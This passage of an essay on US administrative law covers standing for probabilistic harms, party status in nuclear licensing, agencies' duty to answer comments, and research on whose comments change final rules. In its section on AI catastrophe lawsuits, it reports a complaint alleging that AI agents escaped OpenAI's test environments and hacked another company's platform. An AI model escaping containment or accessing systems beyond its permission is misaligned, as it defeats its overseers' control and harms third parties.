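- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 = 3.9 cancers

The court inferred that two to four members would get cancer because of the rule, and said this was enough. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is about 92% using the industry's figure and 98% using the agency's. For any particular member, though, it is below 0.001%. How likely the injury looks therefore depends on whether the judge considers the group or a single member.

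NRDC still lost the case, because the treaty decisions it relied on were not law that a court could enforce.

### Public Citizen's tyres

A year later the D.C. Circuit was much less welcoming, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). After a wave of fatal tyre blowouts, Congress had required cars to warn drivers about underinflated tyres. The consumer group Public Citizen thought the agency's standard was too weak, partly because the warning light could take 20 minutes to come on. It claimed that a stricter rule would prevent crashes that would otherwise hurt several hundred Americans a year, some of them its members.

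Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that combining 130,000 remote claims does not make any of them less remote. He feared that otherwise almost any citizen could challenge almost any regulation, since most rules leave somebody slightly less safe than some alternative would. He thought such disputes belonged with Congress and the president. But earlier rulings, including NRDC's, required him to leave some room for claims about risk. He read them as requiring both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial chance of harm with that increase included, and he invited Public Citizen to supply numbers.

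Public Citizen responded with an estimated added lifetime risk of death of between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Across its membership, that would mean roughly 2 to 11 deaths, a much worse harm than two to four treatable cancers. The D.C. Circuit (2008) rejected the figures as unreliable. The group's statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail for reasons unrelated to pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the warning would come sooner under the proposed trigger, but ignored the 39% in which it would come later. Having rejected the figures, the court did not need to decide whether a risk of that size would have been substantial.

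These were real mistakes, but the group had to win a statistical argument against the agency's specialists before any judge would consider whether the agency had obeyed the law. Winters (2013) lists an objective measure of risk among the perceived benefits of asking plaintiffs for numbers. That benefit depends on good data, which exist for car crashes but not for many newer hazards.

Sentelle (2008), the third judge, would have dismissed the case at the start and objected to the whole probabilistic approach. Kavanaugh and his other colleague wrote that they would have agreed if they had been bound only by the Supreme Court's precedents. The following year, the Supreme Court rejected an argument from membership statistics in *Summers*, so NRDC's arithmetic is probably less secure than it was in 2006. It may survive in a narrower form, because a named member could say that the rule had raised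 their own risk.

Other appeals courts have granted standing more readily. In 2003 the Second Circuit let a man sue over the risk of mad cow disease from eating cattle too sick to stand. The Ninth Circuit found standing in *NRDC v. EPA* (2013), a case about children's exposure to a silver-based pesticide in fabrics.

### Why commenting on a licence was not enough

People with an obvious injury can still fail to get a court to review a licence if they did not enter the agency's hearing in the right way. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) concerned a company's plan to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Fasken, a business with cattle and oil wells in the region, petitioned to intervene, but the NRC found that it had raised no acceptable contention, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal. Texas never asked to intervene, although its governor and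 its environmental agency sent comments on the draft impact statement.

The NRC granted the licence in 2021. Texas and Fasken sued in a different appeals court, which cancelled the licence because it found that the law did not allow private storage away from a reactor. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in June 2025, without deciding whether the storage was legal.

The case depended on the word "party" in the Hobbs Act, which governs court challenges to NRC licences. The Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, lets a "person" aggrieved by an agency's action go to court. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that only the applicant and the intervenors whom the NRC has admitted are parties to a licensing case. Commenting does not make someone a party, much as sending a court a brief in another person's lawsuit does not. The Court also refused to let Texas and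 Fasken avoid the limit by arguing that the NRC had acted entirely outside its powers.

A refused petitioner can still appeal the refusal. But the judges then ask whether the NRC was right to keep the petitioner out, which may have little to do with whether the licence is lawful. If a board rejects the fishing club's flood contention and an appeals court agrees, the club can't sue over the licence, however strong its other arguments are. Speaking at the new mandatory hearing would not help either, because it does not make anyone a party. (For rules, as opposed to licences, the Court suggested that filing a comment may be enough.)

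Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought Texas and Fasken had taken part in the proceeding by any ordinary meaning of the words. Of the 684 pages in the NRC's final impact statement, 173 were about public comments, including theirs. He also pointed out that the agency's own rules had kept Fasken out, which in practice lets the NRC choose who may sue it.

The majority replied that Texas and Fasken had missed their chances. Texas could have petitioned to intervene. Fasken could have argued in the D.C. Circuit that the contention rules were illegal, but it argued only that it had met them. Haemer suggests in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste* that weak advocacy may have contributed to the defeat. An opponent who wants to keep the option of suing should therefore petition to intervene, even if the petition seems unlikely to succeed.

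### A small chance of harm to everyone

Some risks threaten everybody, not just the people who live near a particular site such as a reactor. That alone does not defeat a claim. In the 2007 tyre opinion, the court noted that a mass accident injures each victim separately, and that courts don't turn victims away because there are many of them. The difficulty is that the injury must also be imminent.

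Suppose a group with 500,000 members sues over a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone within ten years. Each member's risk is 129 times the agency's figure for methyl bromide, and the expected number of deaths among members is 500. The skin cancers from methyl bromide would be scattered among NRDC's members, so a few were almost certain to get one. With the technology, there is a 99.9% chance that no member is harmed, however many members the group recruits. But nobody has to guess which members are at risk, because all of them are. A court that looked at the size of each person's risk should find this case much stronger than NRDC's, while a court that required harm to be "certainly impending" would reject it.

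A 1996 D.C. Circuit ruling in a case about forest fires favours the plaintiffs. The court said that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. A catastrophe would be the extreme case. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the 1 in 1,000 figure, though, and the tyre case shows how a court may treat a disputed estimate.

The federal suits over AI catastrophe have failed before reaching any such calculation. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company adopted better safeguards. The judge italicized "could" and "may" in the complaint's claims and found only possible future harms. Hunt's expertise did not help, for the same reason the Sierra Club's had not. An order against OpenAI would also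 not have removed the danger, because its competitors could have kept operating in Hawaii. The judge quoted a California court that had told the plaintiffs in a 2024 suit against OpenAI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge allowed Hunt to try again, and in October 2025 ordered OpenAI to respond to a new complaint and a request for an injunction, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

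Lawyers have proposed several ways around the problem. In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, Bradley and Young oppose a fixed probability threshold because the probability depends on how one describes the injury. With methyl bromide, for example, the chance of cancer is tiny, but some extra exposure to ultraviolet light is close to certain. They recommend that courts take the definition of the injury from the law the plaintiff is suing under. Worries about remote harms would then mostly affect when a court hears a case and what it orders. This seems sensible, but it helps only where some law treats exposure to the risk as a wrong.

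*The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* goes further and finds no basis for the modern rules in the Constitution's text or history. It argues that courts should first ask whether the plaintiff asserts a legal right. In the tyre case, Kavanaugh suggested that Congress could let consumers sue manufacturers for injuries they had actually suffered. That works for car crashes, but compensation afterwards is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* also urged caution about suing before a disaster happens.

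Critics can also sue in state court, because the Constitution's limits on federal judges do not bind state judges. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, among them Public Citizen, asked a California court to freeze development of the most advanced AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. Suing five developers together partly answers the objection about competitors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also opens with events that it says have already happened, such as AI agents escaping OpenAI's test environments in July and hacking another company's platform. This is stronger than claiming that harm "could" or "may" occur, though the victims it names at the start are not the plaintiffs. No defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze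 Frontier AI* (2026) described the case the day after it was filed.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by counting staff time spent responding to the practice it objects to, as long as that work was not preparation for the lawsuit. A nonprofit that has paid people to deal with AI incidents might therefore qualify, but a person whose only claim is the risk of dying in a catastrophe would not.

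## Whether an agency must answer its critics

An outsider with standing must still show that the agency broke the law. Outsiders challenging a rule often do this by showing that the agency ignored a serious comment. The Administrative Procedure Act does not plainly forbid ignoring one. The Act requires an agency to let people comment, consider what they send, and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. It also requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

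Judges gradually read more into the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that agencies give a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Pierce (2012) recounts with some regret that the D.C. Circuit cautioned agencies in 1968 against taking "concise" and "general" literally. Two years later Judge Harold Leventhal of the same court wrote that an agency must take a "hard look" at the issues before it. In hard-look review, a court asks whether the agency considered the important issues and gave reasons, including answers to significant comments.

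### Cement, smoked fish and buried waste

*Portland Cement* (1973) concerned limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set on dust from new cement plants. The EPA relied on tests at existing plants but released the details only after the comment period. Leventhal sent the limits back to the agency because the cement makers' engineers could not criticise tests they had not seen. The EPA then disclosed the details and kept its main limit, which the court upheld in 1975.

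In *Nova Scotia Food* (1977), the Second Circuit added a duty to reply to comments. The Food and Drug Administration had required processors to heat smoked fish to 180°F for half an hour to prevent botulism. Processors had commented that this would make whitefish unsaleable, and the agency did not answer. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish company, holding that an agency may not leave "vital questions" in important comments completely unanswered.

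Companies won both of these cases, but environmentalists lost when they asked for more procedure in a nuclear case. The Atomic Energy Commission had written a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including its waste, when licensing each reactor. It held a hearing without cross-examination and, for its conclusions about waste, relied mainly on a short, confident statement by one official. The D.C. Circuit thought these procedures were inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because courts may not make agencies follow procedures that no statute requires, though an agency may choose to offer cross-examination.

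The same rule came back in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). By then the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainties, but it still told licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release nothing harmful. The Supreme Court upheld this too, saying judges should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That deference applies only if the agency has examined the question, and the NRC lost *New York v. NRC* in 2012 because it had not examined what would happen if no disposal site ever opened.

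*Vermont Yankee* left the legal basis for the two earlier duties uncertain, since the Act does not spell out either. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that *Portland Cement* had a shaky legal foundation. The law professor Paul Verkuil had argued in 1981 that hard-look review as a whole was another judge-invented burden, and he hoped for a second *Vermont Yankee* to end it. Pierce said he and most of his colleagues were "surprised and dismayed" by what the Court did instead.

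### The State Farm test

The Supreme Court decided *State Farm* less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*. The federal car safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under President Reagan, it repealed the requirement. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. Insurance companies sued.

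The Supreme Court held that repealing a rule needs reasons just as making one does. A court should normally set a rule aside if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Did the agency rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider?
2. Did it entirely fail to consider an important aspect of the problem?
3. Does its explanation contradict the evidence before it?
4. Is the decision so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it?

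The car safety agency failed on the second. If detachable belts were useless, it could have required airbags, which it had earlier found effective, and it never explained why it had not considered doing so. The justices agreed unanimously on this point but split five to four over the agency's reasoning on belts.

Courts still use this test. It is fairly modest, because an agency can satisfy it and still make what the judge considers a bad decision. The judge looks only at the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so a good explanation that its lawyers offer later doesn't count.

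### Which comments need an answer

An agency does not have to answer most of the comments it receives, only the significant ones. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit described a significant comment as one that, if true, is relevant to the decision and, if adopted, would require a change in the proposed rule. An agency need not reply to a comment that only speculates or gives no factual or policy basis.

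Suppose an agency proposes to let power stations discharge water at up to 32°C. A member of the fishing club writes that warm water kills fish and the agency should be ashamed of itself. The agency can answer this letter and a thousand like it in one sentence. Another member writes that the agency's main study tested only adult bass, attaches a study in which most larvae died at 30°C, and asks for a limit of 28°C during the spawning season. This member has identified an assumption, offered evidence against it and proposed a specific change. If the agency keeps the 32°C limit without mentioning larvae, the club has a good case under the second question of *State Farm*.

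Attaching the larvae study puts it in the record. Requesting a seasonal limit also helps, because an agency is easier to challenge in court when it ignores an obvious alternative that someone has proposed. People who write comments with a lawsuit in mind also ask what happens if one of the agency's assumptions fails, which is roughly the question on which the EPA lost in 2024.

### Ohio v. EPA

Pollution that forms ozone drifts across state borders, and the Clean Air Act requires states to control what they send downwind. After the EPA tightened its ozone standard from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015, most of the states involved proposed no further controls. In 2022 the EPA announced that it would reject their plans and proposed a federal plan for 23 states.

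The EPA looked for the "knee in the curve", the point at which more spending on pollution controls would bring very little further improvement downwind. A hypothetical example shows why the list of states might matter. Suppose that, with all 23 states, measures costing up to $2,000 per ton of pollution lower downwind ozone by 0.6 parts per billion, and measures costing up to $10,000 per ton lower it by another 0.4. The more expensive measures may look worthwhile. But if 12 states drop out, and their factories accounted for most of the 0.4, the remaining states may have to pay $10,000 per ton for a further reduction of 0.05 parts per billion.

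The Air Stewardship Coalition, an industry group, commented that the EPA would have to redo its modelling and take comments on the results if it treated the state plans differently than it expected. The Portland Cement Association, whose members had benefited from the 1973 case, made a similar point. The EPA replied with a clause under which the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states if any dropped out, but did not explain why the same controls would still be cost-effective.

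Courts then suspended the EPA's rejection of 12 states' plans. Those states produced more than 70% of the emissions the federal plan was meant to address. Ohio, other states and companies including U.S. Steel asked the courts to suspend the federal plan as well.

A court deciding whether to stay a rule, or suspend it during a lawsuit, considers the challenger's chance of winning, the harm to the challenger without a stay, the harm to others with one, and the public interest. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five justices found strong arguments about harm on both sides. A stay would mean dirtier air in downwind states, but without one, companies might spend hundreds of millions of dollars they could never recover. The decision therefore depended on the challengers' chance of winning. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the EPA's clause showed it knew of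 the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The challengers needed only to show that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer, not that the controls were wrong for the remaining states.

Justice Barrett's dissent, which three other justices joined, disputed both steps. She read the coalition's one-sentence comment as a complaint that the EPA had proposed its plan before it finished rejecting the states' plans. She also thought the number of states did not matter, because the EPA appeared to have set its limits from nationwide data on what each kind of equipment costs and achieves. The EPA had explained this in detail in April 2024, but the majority would not consider an explanation that came after the rule.

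Barrett's reading of the comment seems more natural, but the government's own lawyer could not assure the Court that the analysis would come out the same with fewer states. The law firm Sidley concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* that commenters should challenge an agency's factual assumptions early. An agency could also fairly conclude that it should answer every point, even one raised only indirectly.

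### Does the duty make agencies slow or timid?

Many scholars think agencies learned that second lesson decades ago, and that rulemaking has "ossified" as a result. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used the word at a conference in 1990, and Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the full argument in 1992.

McGarity argued that an agency does not know which point a court will care about, so it collects evidence on all of them and writes a justification that may run to hundreds of pages, an effort he called "Herculean". The work takes staff away from other rules. Some rules come out late, others never get beyond a proposal, and the agency may stop proposing rules altogether or turn to informal guidance that does not require public comment. Congress and the White House also require analyses, but McGarity put most of the blame on the courts.

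The best example for opponents of strict court review is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that lost *State Farm*. The law professor Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that it had lost six of its 12 court cases over rules but only one over a recall. The agency gradually moved from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars, which helps only after people have bought them.

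Jason and Susan Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, doubted that such cases were typical. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that required steps such as White House review did not significantly lengthen the time from proposal to final rule. The steps may even have shortened it, though this effect weakened or reversed for long-pending proposals. But courts applied hard-look review throughout those years, so the study could not compare rulemaking with and without it.

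They needed older data for that. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, went through the Federal Register for every rule that the Department of the Interior had proposed for comment between 1950 and 1990. The department's rules cover subjects such as hunting, grazing, mining and endangered species. The Yackees compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. According to Pierce's summary, the data covered 2,718 rules, and the average time from proposal to final rule differed only slightly between the two periods. The department finished most rules within a year and the vast majority within two. The Yackees called the evidence for widespread ossification mixed and relatively weak, but accepted that some rules had been badly delayed.

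Their article also reports a study by William Jordan of rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Jordan found that the agencies recovered at least part of what they had wanted in all but five of 61 cases. They often did so fairly quickly, by explaining the rule better.

Pierce's reply is that the Yackees measured the wrong part of the process. Because a court may reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal, agencies do most of the work before they propose anything. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found an average of four years before the proposal and only a year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to a rule that took two years after its proposal:

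- Time before the proposal: 2 × (4 ÷ 1.5) = 5.3 years
- Total: 5.3 + 2 = 7.3 years

This is doubtful, because a rule on hunting seasons probably needs much less preparation than a limit on a toxic chemical. A long preparation also doesn't show that courts caused it, since the science may have been hard. Pierce also argues that 1975 is the wrong dividing line. Courts had begun burdening agencies earlier, and the Supreme Court partly relieved them in 1973 and 1978.

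Pierce's most important point is that ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes. The White House classes about 100 rules a year as economically significant, and an average over thousands of routine rules is poor evidence about them. The objection is reasonable, but as he admits, it makes the claim much narrower than the one scholars had been making. He also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of these major rules. For now, the Yackees have good evidence that answering critics does not slow the ordinary rule, but McGarity and Pierce may well be right about the most important rules, which outsiders are also most likely to fight over.

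### Repealing rules without comment

The day after *Ohio*, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* (2024) and ended Chevron deference. Since 1984, that doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, but *State Farm* still governs an agency's handling of facts and policy. A comment arguing that a rule exceeds the statute is now a greater legal risk to the agency, whether it comes from a refinery or an environmental group.

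In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules that were "facially unlawful" under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Ohio v. EPA*, which the EPA lost for not answering comments. In the White House memorandum *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told them to skip public comment where the Act's "good cause" exception allows. That exception covers cases in which comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The memorandum's reasoning is that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary where the law requires repeal.

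Defenders of the policy stress, in an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that a rule is valid only if a law passed by Congress authorises it, but people usually disagree about whether it does. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, add that an agency which changes its mind about the law often has several ways to fix a rule, and comments help it choose. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit required comment even for repealing a rule that the agency had issued improperly. But in 2026 the same court excused an agency's thin explanation for a change of position because the judges agreed that the law left the agency no choice.

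Few agencies had relied on the memorandum's theory by August 2026, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz, so the courts have had little opportunity to rule on it. Agencies have more often claimed good cause on other grounds. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count showing that agencies issued about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 without notice and comment. That share is not unusual, since the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had skipped a proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of others between 2003 and 2010. The kind of rule for which agencies claim an exception has changed more than the share.

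One such rule, in September 2025, restricted commercial driving licences for people who live outside the United States. The trucking regulator said safety was too urgent to wait for comments, but conceded that it lacked good evidence linking a driver's home country to crashes. In November the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the rule, finding that the regulator had probably not shown good cause. Judge Henderson dissented, partly because she expected a rush of applicants while the regulator took comments. The regulator then received more than 8,000 comments, according to Transport Topics' *Appeals Court Pauses Challenge to FMCSA CDL Rule*. The challengers had won a delay and a chance to be heard, but in February the regulator reissued the rule with what the Federal Register's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026) describes as minor revisions.

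In July 2025 the EPA postponed pollution deadlines for steel plants without first taking comments. It took comments afterwards and issued a final version of the rule in December. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the first version, because the later comment period left the court with no meaningful relief to give. The steel plants had their extra time from the start. An agency may therefore face no consequence for skipping advance comment unless a challenger can get a stay quickly.

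Courts have been stricter about some other shortcuts. A district judge struck down parts of a 2026 rule on immigration appeals, which the government had called procedural, because many people would have lost their appeals automatically. The government has appealed the ruling. The EPA also asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the agency's 2024 soot limits, so that it would not have to write a repeal and answer public comments. The court refused in June (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

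Opponents of regulation have used the same duties against the Biden administration's rules. Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, compares *Ohio* with a case in which the Chamber of Commerce defeated a rule on share buybacks, partly because the securities regulator had not answered its comments. Airlines persuaded the Fifth Circuit to cancel a rule on disclosing extra fees after the Transportation Department admitted that it had not let them comment on a critical study, essentially the same failure as in *Portland Cement*. In August the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states against standards for cookers, including gas stoves, that the Energy Department had issued without first asking for comments.

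These challengers all wanted a court to cancel a rule for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act allows that, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides it does not, a fishing club that proves an agency ignored its comment might win relief only for its own members.

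## Whose comments change final rules

An agency must answer serious comments but can still reject them. For about thirty years, political scientists and lawyers have studied how often comments change rules, and whose comments do. They usually compare the proposed rule with the final one and ask who wanted the differences. Most of these studies find that businesses get the changes they want most often, but they are less convincing on whether comments caused those changes.

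### Business comments and everyone else's

In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Unlike earlier studies, theirs found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. They sent more than 57% of the comments in the sample, and public-interest groups sent 6%, according to *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011). These were low-profile rules that drew about 42 comments each, so the result may not apply to rules that get newspaper coverage.

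More recently, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) looked directly at the role of money in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. They studied the rules that put the Dodd-Frank Act into effect, which Congress passed in 2010 to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The database covers more than 260,000 comments and over 6,000 organisations (Carpenter, 2022). It includes over 800 actions by seven agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, and combines the proposed and final texts with each organisation's wealth, political spending and lobbying. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part.

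A rich bank that comments could also do better than a poor group because it can hire people who write better comments, officials may expect it to sue, and it may be lobbying them in private. A critic would need to know which of these matters most to judge whether a good comment from a poor group would succeed.

### Before the public sees a proposal

The best evidence on private lobbying comes from Wagner and colleagues, who followed 90 rules that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The law required the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest existing plants achieved, so the agency needed a lot of data from the companies it was about to regulate.

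The EPA's files list an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before the proposal came out. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and 86 written exchanges that followed the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7, so at least a quarter of the rules involved no contact with them.

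During the comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public-interest groups sent 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on 48% of them. The comment period was still very unequal, with about 15 industry comments for each public-interest comment, but by this measure it was much fairer than the earlier informal contacts, where the ratio was about 120 to 1.

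The EPA did not have to record the earlier contacts, so the true number is probably higher. Former EPA employees told the researchers that the agency had not favoured one side when deciding what to log.

Companies had good reasons to start early. One corporate official described spending about nine months turning the company's design standards into a 300-page draft rule, which it gave to the EPA before the agency had really started work. Public-interest groups may not know that a rule is coming, because the EPA does not write to them for data. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, has compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that happens elsewhere.

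A study that compares only the proposed rule with the final one will miss any influence on the agency before the proposal. Suppose that EPA staff first consider a 28°C limit on the warm water discharged by power stations. The power companies supply data showing that this would be expensive, and the agency proposes 32°C. A fishing club then comments that the limit should be 28°C, the companies ask for 33°C, and the final rule sets it at 31°C. A researcher would record a one-degree change in the club's favour and miss the four-degree change the companies had won before the proposal.

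Wagner and colleagues could not measure this kind of influence either, because industry often became involved before the EPA had written a first draft, so there was no earlier version to compare with the proposal.

Better disclosure would help show who influences rules. Agencies generally don't have to publish the contacts they have before proposing a rule, but the agencies working on Dodd-Frank disclosed many of theirs. Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* uses these records and roughly 8,000 comment letters to study the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account.

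Lobbyists can also go to the White House budget office, which reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had.

A company can still get a final rule changed by suing and then negotiating a settlement. Wagner and colleagues cite a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 people and organisations, of whom only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some points in the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, which undid part of what they had gained.

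### What counts as a change

Wagner and colleagues also found that about 83% of the significant changes between proposed and final rules weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures are weaker evidence of business influence than they appear. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weaker requirement and public-interest groups for every stronger one. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Their coders also agreed poorly about changes that favoured public-interest groups, partly because there were so few. And the EPA may sometimes have proposed more than it wanted, expecting to give some of it up.

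Rules that drew more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes also rose with the number of public-interest comments, and environmental groups were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Perhaps big, contentious rules attracted more comments from everybody and also changed more.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to address this problem by examining the individual requirements within each rule. They used a language model to help split EPA rules into 12,243 requirements and match each one to the comments that discussed it. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the remaining difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

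Commenters had addressed only 684 of the requirements. Even if the EPA revised all 684, nearly nine in ten of its revisions were to requirements that no matched comment had mentioned. Many of these revisions probably came from White House review, fear of lawsuits or the staff's own second thoughts, though the matching may have missed some comments, and a good objection to one requirement can lead an agency to rewrite several others.

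It is also hard to tell whether a requirement has changed in a way that matters. Changing one character, from "32°C" to "30°C", could cost a power company millions, while rewriting a whole paragraph for clarity may cost it nothing. Fan and Yao first used software to measure how similar the two texts were. Among the most discussed requirements, the software classified 58 as "merely edited". When the researchers read the texts without seeing the software's labels, they put only 15 in that category. Nearly all the others had changed enough to affect what a company would have to do.

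Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used language models to search 42.3 million comments, sent to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026, for wording or ideas that final rules had adopted. Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases in which the model had found copied wording and confirmed 80% of them.

Another large study, by Love, covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. It checked whether the binding text had changed when an agency cited a comment, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The success rates in these studies differ widely, mainly because each one divides by something different:

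| Study | Out of every 100 | How many came with a matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Significant issues that commenters raised about EPA air rules | 59 |
| Love | Citations of comments by agencies | About 33 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Comments matched to a provision that the agency modified | 23, of which 11 in the commenter's own words |
| Spangher and colleagues | Comments matched to a provision that the agency added | 58, of which 26 in the commenter's own words |

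None of these figures measures an ordinary comment's chance of success. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency reply, and their figures leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same. An agency that had already decided to make a change may also use a commenter's words in the final rule because they are convenient.

Many commenters want a proposed rule to stay as it is. If the power companies are happy with 32°C, they will write to defend it against the fishing club, and they win if the number stays. About half of the proposed provisions that Spangher and colleagues traced into final rules were unchanged. Some of those had probably faced serious opposition, but a count of changes cannot show which.

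Wagner and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting refusals to strengthen a rule as wins for industry. On that count, industry came out ahead on 80% of the rules, compared with 87% when they counted only changes. In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) used movements in share prices within the day, rather than the text of the rules, as evidence of banks' influence on Federal Reserve rules. Investors can value a clause that the agency left alone as easily as one it rewrote, but this method can't measure the influence of the fishing club, which has no shareholders.

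### What persuades an agency

Lawyers who comment for companies think technical arguments are most effective, according to Wagner and colleagues. An agency can often fix a technical fault without giving up its policy, and a fault it leaves in place may become the basis of a lawsuit. A case study of the federal workplace safety agency, cited by Wagner and colleagues, found that formal comments were the most influential kind of advice because they carried an immediate risk of litigation.

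Libgober and Rashin, however, read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most simply gave information, while few mentioned going to the courts or Congress (Fan and Yao). Officials may already assume that a large bank could sue, or they may just find the information useful. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules, so fear of a lawsuit would have to influence rules mostly through cases that never reached a judgment.

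The size of the requested change also matters. An agency that makes a large, unexpected addition to a rule may have to ask for comments again, but removing a requirement seldom makes that necessary. Companies that have already shaped the proposal in private may need only small corrections. A group seeing it for the first time is more likely to object to the whole approach, which is the hardest kind of comment for an agency to accept at this stage.

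Different commenters also make different arguments. In the data from Spangher and colleagues, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority. Labour unions wrote most about safety. Individuals raised a wide range of concerns, most often the environment and public health. Agencies must address costs and legal authority in nearly every major rule, so industry and law firms tend to write about issues officials already have to discuss.

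Ordinary people can write useful comments too. By the same researchers' count, nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical, and about 30% of all comments showed specialised knowledge. Commenting with partners may also help. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. If the fishing club gets a hotel owners' association and a group of river scientists to sign its comment on bass larvae, the agency will find it harder to treat the comment as one club's complaint.

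### Mass campaigns

Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, between 2000 and 2007, and about 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that a small number of proposals received a large share of the comments. Organised campaigns, in which a group gives its supporters a letter to send, account for many of the biggest totals.

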